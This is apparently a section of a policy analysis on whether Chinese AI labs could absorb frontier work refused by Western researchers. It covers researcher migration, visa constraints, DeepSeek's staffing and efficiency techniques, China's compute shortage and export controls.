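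Chinese companies are keen to recruit. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had booths at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, according to KrASIA. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance said, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student had also heard a rumour that staff at Microsoft's Beijing lab couldn't use the same cloud services as their American colleagues, and thought it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company if that was true. Working for one doesn't always mean leaving America, since ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle. Recent returnees told The Economist that good jobs, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition in China.

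Senior people have more of these choices than junior ones. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) cites Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Sixty days is probably plenty for someone whom three labs are trying to hire, but it may feel very short to an engineer two years out of graduate school.

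### Would visa holders hold back?

Visa holders have more to lose, so they would probably be less likely to join a refusal, but the effect on its size may be modest. In a team of 100 with 30 visa holders, if 40% of the others refuse but only 20% of the visa holders do, 34 people stop work, compared with 40 if both groups refuse at the 40% rate. If no visa holders refuse, 28 people stop. The difference could decide whether a pledge that requires a minimum number of people takes effect. If the minimum is 35, the pledge would take effect if visa holders joined at the same rate as everyone else, but not if they joined at half that rate.

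This would weaken a refusal, but it has little to do with China, since Indian and French engineers on H-1B visas have the same 60 days. The people who carried on would also still be at an American lab, so the work would stay in the United States. The lab might find it harder to replace Americans with newly hired visa holders. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports a second order in September that calls for closer scrutiny of employers, particularly those accused of laying off American staff while using the H-1B programme.

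The expectation that visa holders would hold back from refusing is based on their incentives. The talent counts are not direct evidence for it, because they show only where people studied and where they work. A good test would compare visa holders with citizens on the same team during an actual refusal.

### Would dismissals send people to China?

The opposite worry is that a lab would dismiss Chinese staff who refused, and that some would then take their skills to a Chinese competitor. As a rough baseline, ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan's follow-up had returned to China after six years. A Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back. Neither figure is about people who had just lost their jobs, and a deadline could increase the share who return.

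Suppose American labs dismissed 300 Chinese visa holders for refusing, which would be an extraordinary number. If 10% to 30% of them went to China, that would be 30 to 90 people. About 4,200 of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample already work there, and the sample covers only 40% of that year's NeurIPS authors. The comparison understates the risk if some of those who left had run very large training projects, because a few people can carry a lot of unwritten know-how. Li calls this "the tacit layer" and says that it is what stops moving when borders tighten, but mass dismissals could start some of it moving again.

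But whether these people would do the refused work in China depends on why they refused. Someone who quit because she thought superintelligence might kill everyone is unlikely to go and build it in Hangzhou, but someone who objected to the American military using Gemini might be happy to work on a ByteDance video model, or even a frontier model. Colleagues who never objected to the work are more likely than either to do it in China.

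The two worries also partly offset each other. If visa holders mostly keep working, few will lose their jobs for refusing, so few will leave for China that way. A large outflow would require many of them to refuse, labs to dismiss them despite their scarce skills, and American rivals not to hire them. Labs and the US government control much of that. A lab worried about losing know-how to China has a strong reason to keep employing Chinese staff who refuse, even if it has to give them other work.

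## Who staffs the leading Chinese labs?

The leading Chinese labs employ both researchers who trained in China and returnees, Chinese-origin researchers who studied or worked abroad and now work in China. The labs would need both groups to take up refused work. Returnees matter more for the objection because a refusal in the West might increase their number, but it wouldn't increase the number of researchers trained in China.

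### How many go back

The best evidence on how often top researchers leave America for China comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who tracked all 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten worked at Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

Of the 87, 41 work for American companies and 40 are professors at American universities. The other six are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts. The stay rate of 87% is close to the historical norm of about 90% for Chinese researchers who come to America for a doctorate. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that he found this "honestly quite surprising", as KrASIA reports. The six years included a pandemic, long visa delays and a series of criminal cases against Chinese scientists, which could have driven more researchers to leave. In a 2021 survey,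 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

Of the ten who went to China, two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and spent time at Facebook's AI lab and at Google Brain. According to ifeng's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg article, an Apple executive who heard that Yang was going home suggested that he work from the company's Beijing office. Yang founded Moonshot AI in 2023. By the summer of 2026, investors valued it at $35 billion, and its Kimi K3 model was one of the strongest Chinese rivals to the American models.

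Yang's career shows that one returnee can matter more than the other nine combined. Still, only ten of the 100 researchers returned in six years, an average of fewer than two a year, and only four of the ten went into companies. The sample is also small: if these 100 were a random draw from all such researchers, the true share of returnees could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%.

The follow-up also leaves out people who arrived in America after 2019, who may be more willing to leave. AI Domain News (2026), a blog, cites The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors, in which only 12% of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees returned in 2019, but a larger share did by 2025. A blog's summary is weak evidence, but the increase is plausible because someone who finished a doctorate in 2025 had far better jobs to go back to than someone who finished in 2015.

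### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to trace where everyone named on DeepSeek's first five papers had worked or studied. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that adds two papers and raises the number of authors from 223 to 356.

The update has career histories for 271 of the authors. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, compared with 55.2% a year earlier. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Eighty authors had been at a US institution, and they were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

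The update also looks at a "Key Team" of 31 people who are named on all seven papers. Only ten had spent their whole careers in China, so the core of DeepSeek seems to be more international than the rest of the company. Part of the difference may come from how DeepSeek credits its staff. Its V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance. If those people were less likely than the engineers to have studied abroad, the 53.5% figure overstates the share of researchers who trained only in China.

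A bigger problem probably pushes the figure the other way. OpenAlex does not reliably distinguish people who share a name, as many Chinese researchers do. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell manufacturer and several drug companies among the American employers of DeepSeek's authors. It also describes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. OpenAlex has very likely merged the records of some DeepSeek staff with those of other people.

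Such a mix-up makes a researcher who never left China look like one who did, so the true home-trained share may well be higher than 53.5%. Mix-ups may also help explain why the US-affiliated authors have so many citations, because a merged profile includes the other person's citations as well as their employers. On the other hand, OpenAlex takes affiliations only from publications, so it would miss someone who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there.

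Even at face value, these authors' American experience was mostly brief and academic. Of the 49 with US affiliations in the 2025 study, 31 had been in the country for only a year. The study lists every US institution they had been at. Most are universities, Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't appear at all. DeepSeek seems to have built its early models with almost nobody who had worked at an American frontier lab, which is strong evidence that a Chinese company can do good work without such people. It recruited heavily from Chinese universities and institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates account for 53 authors in the 2025 study, and Peking University for 21.

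### Do the two studies conflict?

One study finds that about nine in ten Chinese researchers in America stay there, while the other finds that most of DeepSeek's US-trained authors went home. Both can be true because the studies start with different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America, 100 of them go back to China, and ten of those join DeepSeek. Someone who followed the original 1,000 would report that 10% went back. Someone who started from DeepSeek's staff list would find ten people with American experience, all of whom went back, and would miss the 900 who stayed.

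Zegart and Johnston therefore overstate their case when they write that researchers who train in the United States "are not retained". Their data can't show that, because a researcher who stays at Google for her whole career has no reason to be an author on a DeepSeek paper. The update's finding that people who spent longer in America were no less likely to go home has the same problem. It rests on 13 people with five or more years in the country, nearly all of whom are in the data because they joined a project in Hangzhou. Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is the better guide to what Chinese staff at American labs do in ordinary times.

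### Recent moves, in both directions

The most prominent returnee of the past year is Yao Shunyu. He went from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Princeton, then joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. In December 2025 Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, made him its chief AI scientist at 27. According to 零态LT (2026), Tencent's recruiters had picked him out at a conference in 2024 and stayed in touch for over a year. They wanted someone who could build agents into WeChat and Tencent's other consumer products (Caixin Global, 2026). "It feels great to be back in China," he said at his first public appearance in the job (Yu, 2026).

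Yao's former colleague Tian Yonglong soon followed him to Tencent. Tian had worked at Google DeepMind and then alongside Yao at OpenAI, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*. He joined Tencent in July 2026, and by September he was in charge of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and reported to Yao (TechNode, 2026). People who move can bring former teammates after them, so departures may come in clusters, and a refusal that broke up a team in San Francisco might cause one.

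However, Tencent lost someone just as important in the same month. Yao Xingcheng, who ran pre-training for its Hunyuan models, left in July for Thinking Machines Lab, the American start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入OpenAI前CTO所创AI公司*, Tencent already paid him tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars) a year, and the new job pays clearly more.

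If staff at an American lab walked out, the lab would look for replacements, and some of the best candidates work for Chinese companies. A strike could therefore draw some researchers out of China as well as lead others to move there.

Lists of famous returnees can mislead readers about how many frontier AI researchers are moving. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) picks ten from "dozens" who moved in the first half of the year. They include an astronomer, a neurobiologist who studies smell in flies, and an energy scientist who left Cambridge for Hong Kong. Two or three work on AI, such as Ling Haibin, who created the first plant-identification app, but none of the ten appears to be from a frontier lab.

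### Why people go back

Most of the reasons returnees give have nothing to do with what Western labs build. According to ifeng, one researcher who had been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said on a podcast that he joined the Chinese lab Zhipu because his wife lived in China. Guo Yichen, a founder with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard, wanted to be near his family after more than ten years abroad. He also found that investors, officials and customers in China valued his background more than anyone in Silicon Valley would have.

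Government money helps recruitment, though it is unlikely to sway anyone whom Tencent or Thinking Machines wants to hire. Shenzhen offers qualifying founders up to one million yuan, about $150,000, and a district of Beijing provides housing, offices and investment. China launched its national recruitment programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008, and cities then set up their own versions, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. Across all the sciences, the number of researchers returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over that period came from the United States.

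Refusal would directly affect one of these motives, the wish to work at the frontier. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that China had few places to do frontier AI research five or ten years ago, and that this has changed. If all the American labs stopped frontier work, Chinese labs would be the obvious place to continue it. Ambitious researchers who had never objected to the work might leave for that reason alone. The 87% stay rate would be a poor guide to how many would go, because it comes from years when American labs led the field.

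If American labs employed 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers in frontier work, 16 or 17 of them would return to China in a normal year at the rate found in the follow-up. A fivefold rise would bring that to about 80, some of whom would go to universities. The effect of so few people would depend mostly on what they knew.

### China's limits on leaving

The Chinese government is recruiting abroad while also trying to keep its best people from leaving. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel overseas (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). Its sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). In September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children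 of some executives in AI and chips also need approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that this is not a blanket ban and that it's unclear how many families the rule covers.

One trigger seems to have been Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the purchase deepened officials' fears of losing technology and talent. New rules on outbound investment followed, which since July have limited companies' ability to send technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

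These unpublished approvals are separate from a public regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026. The regulation lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may threaten China's industrial or technological security. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the restrictions "sweeping". Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, read the text more narrowly. They say that officials need an actual violation and can't stop someone just because of her job or employer. But they also warn companies to check whether a conversation abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to review the case of any employee who plans to join a foreign competitor. Even the narrow reading might therefore not reassure an engineer who knows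 a lot about training methods.

These limits make it more likely that China could take up refused work, because they keep the people who would do it in China and make it harder for American labs to hire them as replacements. They do not stop everyone from leaving, since Yao Xingcheng moved to Thinking Machines after Bloomberg's first report. They may also backfire. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious young people might leave before they become important enough to need permission.

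The same limits give a Chinese researcher in California a reason to stay there. If she joins a leading lab in Beijing and does well, she may need official approval to visit her old friends or to move back to America if the job disappoints her.

### What a returnee knows that papers leave out

Papers mostly describe what worked, but a lab that trains large models also learns a great deal from what didn't, such as a promising method that failed at ten times the size or a data source that made the model worse. Very large training runs also require experience in handling problems, because chips fail, the model's error can suddenly jump, and someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy or start again. DeepSeek's V3 paper reports that its run had no irrecoverable jumps, but a rival can't learn how to avoid them from that sentence.

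Yao's first months at Tencent suggest what an experienced person can change. 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, reports that Tencent had a lot of poor training data and that Yao threw out much of it. He also moved the Hunyuan team's attention from public leaderboards to what users wanted, and had the team design the model together with Tencent's chatbot app. None of this is secret, but it may take someone who has seen the benefits of better data elsewhere to persuade a large company to discard data it spent years collecting.

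It is hard to tell how much difference Yao made. Tencent released a preview of its rebuilt model in April 2026 and the full version, Hy3, around the start of July. The company says the full version makes half as many common-sense errors as the preview. But Tencent ran the tests itself, and it also put more compute into post-training between the two versions, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

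The formula for the absorption share gives a rough idea of how much such knowledge could matter. With the same invented lag of eight months, Chinese labs would supply 33% of the lost progress in the first year after a total stop, assuming they keep the old frontier's speed. If returnees saved them two months of dead ends, the lag would in effect be six months and the share would rise to 50%. Over four years, the same two months would raise the share only from 83% to 88%. Returnees would therefore matter most to someone who hopes to delay progress with a short refusal.

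Two months may be an overestimate. Each researcher at a large lab knows her own part of the work well and the rest only roughly. Yao, for instance, was an expert on agents, so Tencent still needed someone else to run pre-training. This knowledge normally goes out of date quickly as American labs move on to new methods. If those labs stopped work completely, it would stay useful for longer, because their last experiments would remain the most advanced until a Chinese lab overtook them.

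### Would someone who refuses on moral grounds do the work in China?

None of the returnees described here is on record as having left because of a moral objection to the work. A researcher who had refused work on moral grounds might still move to China for other reasons, such as to be near ageing parents, but a Chinese lab would probably want to hire her for the same work she had refused. Tencent, for example, would not pay millions of dollars for a pre-training expert and then assign her to something unrelated.

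A researcher who refuses the work could still contribute to it from a different job, perhaps at a university. Stanford SCCEI finds that returning scientists boost the researchers who work with them, and five of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up became professors. A professor who won't train a frontier model may still teach students who go on to do so, so someone who objects to the work being done anywhere would also need to think about what she teaches.

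A researcher who objected only to the Pentagon as a customer would find it easier to take similar work in China, but she would give up some of the freedom that let her refuse. Researchers who quit a lab in San Francisco can usually take a job in another country, though those on visas may have to hurry, while a senior researcher who quits a lab in Beijing may need permission to leave the country.

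## How do Chinese labs build strong models with fewer chips?

Chinese labs have plenty of able researchers but far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so chips probably limit how much of the work Western researchers refuse they could take up. They have still built models close to the American frontier, mainly by getting more out of each chip. DeepSeek has published its methods in unusual detail, and its papers suggest that chips still matter, although some people concluded from its success that they hardly do.

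DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China after the first US export controls in October 2022. The chip does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 that Americans could buy, but it passes data to neighbouring chips more slowly. The US banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

### Running only part of the model

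Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 61 layers. All but the first three contain 257 small networks called experts. One expert processes every token. For each token, a router scores the other 256, picks the top eight and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

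The router can easily end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the rest sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses between them. After every training step, it lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

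A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but not storage, since the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips, which have to send tokens to each other over the H800's slow links. Without further work, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four eight-chip machines and scheduled the work so that chips send one batch of data while they compute on another.

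*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training V3, a mixture of experts, takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. V3's base model also beat Llama on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. But Llama was easy to beat on efficiency because Meta had chosen a dense design. The closed American labs may well use mixtures of experts too, but they publish too little for anyone to make the same comparison with their models.

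### Compressed memory and coarser numbers

A model generates each token by using a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. This store grows with the length of the conversation and can fill a chip's memory.

V3 stores a compressed version of the keys and values and reconstructs them when needed. A standard design of the same size would keep 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 keeps 576. At two bytes per number, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token across all 61 layers, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues give. They put Llama 3.1 405B at 516 kilobytes. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 would need about 7 gigabytes, while Llama would need about 52 gigabytes, which is most of an H800's memory.

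DeepSeek also saved computing power by using less precise numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory for whatever it stores that way. An 8-bit format has at most 256 distinct values, so if a large block of numbers shares one scale and one number is huge, the small ones can be rounded to zero. DeepSeek limits this problem by scaling numbers in small groups, often of 128, so that an outlier affects only its own group.

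DeepSeek also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up long lists of 8-bit products, which produced errors of almost 2% in one test. V3's software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic. The fix was patient engineering rather than a conceptual breakthrough, and a team that knew the chip less well might have given up on 8-bit training.

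### Scoring answers against each other

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to post-training is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model answers the same question several times, and a program or another model scores each answer. The algorithm then compares each score with the average for the group:

advantage of an answer = its score − the average score of the group

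Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It also limits how much one batch can change the model, and it can penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version.

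Older methods usually train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that network. The method still takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write all those answers. The model also learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. When DeepSeek later generated practice tasks for V3.2, it kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, probably for this reason.

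### Did V3 really cost $5.6 million?

A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic in a training run as six operations per active parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using the 250 billion operations per token from Zhao and colleagues, who include the work of attention, the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁴.

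DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long documents and 5,000 for post-training, or 2.788 million in total. With 2,048 chips, pre-training would have taken 54 days, which matches DeepSeek's "less than two months". Each chip would have needed to perform about 340 trillion useful operations a second. That is around 35% of the H800's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers, or half that percentage with 8-bit numbers, which is plausible for a run of this size. The figures are consistent without assuming that DeepSeek secretly used many more chips for this run.

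At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 2.788 million chip-hours cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek says this covers only the official training run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data, as well as salaries and the price of the chips. If an H800 cost $30,000, to take a round number, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, not counting buildings or electricity.

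The $10,000 figure for post-training is even more misleading. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the figure seems to leave out the cost of making that model.

The $5.6 million figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final run for a lab that already knows exactly what to do. It's a poor guide to what a Chinese lab would have to spend to take over frontier work that Americans had refused, because much of that cost is in working out what to do.

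### What the newer models added

DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in September 2025 and described it fully in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling a document's length roughly quadruples this computation. V3.2 first scores the earlier tokens with a small network that needs little compute, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token document, that is about one in 64 tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality.

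The company also used much more computing power for post-training. V3's post-training took about 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pre-training, while DeepSeek says V3.2's used more than 10% as much computing power as its pre-training. DeepSeek trained V3.2 in more than 1,800 artificial environments, with tasks such as planning a trip within a budget, and on real software problems.

V4, released as a preview in April 2026, goes further. Some of its layers merge every four tokens into one entry before they choose which entries to read. Others merge every 128 tokens and read all of the results. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when the text is a million tokens long, the largest version needs 27% of V3.2's operations for each new token and 10% of its attention memory. It stores most of its experts in 4-bit numbers. For post-training, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as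 mathematics and programming, then distilled these models into one by training it to imitate all of them.

V4's training went less smoothly than V3's. The model's error kept jumping, and returning to an earlier saved copy didn't prevent further jumps. DeepSeek found two fixes but says it doesn't fully understand why they work.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and each expert layer uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. In about three quarters of its layers, K3 replaces ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it reads. Moonshot says in its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) that K3's overall "scaling efficiency" is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. The figure is Moonshot's own and combines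 the effects of the new design, better data and better training methods.

Despite all these savings, the training runs have grown:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

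The last column applies the same rule of thumb to each model, with K2's figures from *Kimi K2* (2025). These labs have used their savings to build bigger models rather than to buy fewer chips. V4 took about three times as much arithmetic as V3, and its pre-training would have lasted more than five months on V3's cluster at the same speed. K3 has 104 billion active parameters according to Kimi's model card, more than three times as many as K2. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on no more text than K2, it would have needed roughly as much arithmetic as V4.

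Efficient designs may also have a hidden drawback. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) suggests that sparse attention holds open-weight models back, on the grounds that they began to fall further behind closed models at about the time their makers adopted it. The timing is weak evidence, because DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the gap already seemed to be widening, and it partly blamed open models' continued use of ordinary attention. A shortage of compute would explain a widening gap at least as well.

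### Why efficiency doesn't replace chips

DeepSeek says V3.2 has a narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it had "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning fewer operations. The company planned to fix this with more pre-training compute, and V4 seems to be the result.

A more efficient method also helps every lab once it is published. Suppose American labs have five times as much compute as Chinese labs, and DeepSeek publishes a method that makes each chip three times as productive. Both groups can now do three times as much, so the ratio is still five to one. The American labs may even have found the method already and not published it.

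A refusal would change this, possibly in the objectors' favor. If every American lab stopped frontier work, none would use DeepSeek's next efficiency gain to pull further ahead, so all of the benefit would go towards closing the gap. In the formula for the absorption share, better methods would raise r, the speed of Chinese progress after the stop. Efficiency is therefore worth more to Chinese labs during an American stop than in an ordinary race, but the benefit still scales with the number of chips they have.

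Experiments take up many of those chips. To test just two of V3's design choices, DeepSeek trained four versions of a model with 229 billion parameters. By the same rule of thumb, those four runs took about 8.5% as much arithmetic as V3's whole pre-training. Both ideas worked, and the report doesn't count the ideas that failed. The share may be much higher at American labs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, not to the final training of released models.

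A popular model can easily use more computation serving users than it did in training. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. If people used V3 to process a trillion tokens a day, the computation would match that of its pre-training after about six weeks.

Weaker models can make this worse by thinking for longer. A special version of DeepSeek's V3.2 was rated almost the same as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro in competitive programming, at 2,701 against 2,708, but it used about 77,000 tokens per problem where Gemini used 22,000. DeepSeek made up for some of its shortage of training compute, but that version takes more chip time each time someone uses it.

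Slow links between chips also limit how fast a model can write. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could write at most 67 tokens a second for each user on a cluster with ordinary network connections, but about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer system of 72 tightly linked chips. These are theoretical limits, and real systems fall well short of them. Much of the time in a reinforcement learning run goes to generating the model's answers, so slow links delay research as well as chatbot replies.

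R1 was famously cheap, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 "was not priced as a discount substitute". Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens that users send and $15 per million that the model writes. It advises anyone running K3 themselves to link at least 64 chips.

### How much compute China has

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips in each country. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The estimate came from a sample that covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the total, and Chinese companies say little about their hardware. Epoch also assigned machines to countries by location, so China's share would leave out chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia. Both countries have built a great deal since, so I would treat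 five to one only as a rough guide to the gap in 2025.

Chinese-made chips fill part of the gap. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's, and DeepSeek tested one of V4's communication methods on both. The method sped up ordinary use of the model by 1.5 to 1.73 times, compared with software that lacked it. The test shows that V4 can run on Huawei's chips, but not that DeepSeek trained it on them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training of V4 models on a large Ascend system. Pre-training a frontier model is harder, because many more chips have to work together for weeks.

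The number of chips may matter more than their quality. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours export controls, projected in late 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Even if the true figure were three times as high, Chinese factories could not soon replace the chips that the controls keep out.

Chinese labs also use whatever Nvidia chips they can get. In its notes on K3's benchmarks, Kimi says it ran some tests on H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. The official version of one of those tests uses H100s.

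### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally get around the controls by renting chips abroad. The rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a data centre in Malaysia could buy them and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. For example, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

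A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to give Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. How well the rule works depends on how many licences the department grants and how well it can tell who is really using a data centre.

A week later, the Business Times reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The newspaper also reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. The new rule could delay that release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

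All of this comes from unnamed people "familiar with the matter", and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper. Only one person gave reasons for Z.ai's delay, and blamed it partly on American labs' better defences against distillation. The rule was a week old at the time, so it can hardly have caused much of the delay so far. Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. People close to a company may exaggerate the harm from a rule they want Washington to drop, though a company may also play the harm down to reassure investors.

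That same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, the design partly makes up for the lost compute.

If Moonshot's forecast is right, and each release is no bigger an improvement than before, the company would progress at half its former speed. Suppose all the Chinese labs slowed by this much just as the American labs stopped. With the hypothetical eight-month lag from the earlier example, the share of lost progress that the Chinese labs made up over two years would fall from 67% to 17%. Any plausible number of returning researchers would change that share far less. But a lab that releases half as often may improve its models more with each release, so the true fall would probably be smaller.

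Refusals by Western researchers would not ease this shortage. If researchers leave a lab in San Francisco, its chips stay there, and export controls still apply to those chips. A Chinese lab would have to take chips from its own experiments or customers to start on the refused work. This makes it hard to take up work that needs a frontier training run. The shortage is a much smaller obstacle to work that adapts an existing model. Fine-tuning a model for a particular customer, for example, may take a few thousand chip-hours, which any large Chinese lab can spare.

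### When AI does more of the research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also doesn't directly measure how much faster the work goes. If human time were the only bottleneck and Claude's share took none of it, the same staff could do at most 1.35 times as much work. But such fast growth matters for the objection even if the exact number is off.

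An AI researcher is a copy of a model running on chips, so a lab with five times the compute can run about five times as many copies and also give them more experiments to do. As AI does more of the work, a lab's progress depends more on its compute and less on how many people it employs.

Automated researchers would mostly hurt Chinese labs, because their advantage is in people and competition would depend increasingly on chips. The roughly 10,400 NeurIPS authors who work in China would add less to what its labs could do, and so would a researcher who returned from OpenAI. Automated researchers would also need the same scarce chips that the labs use to train models and serve paying customers.

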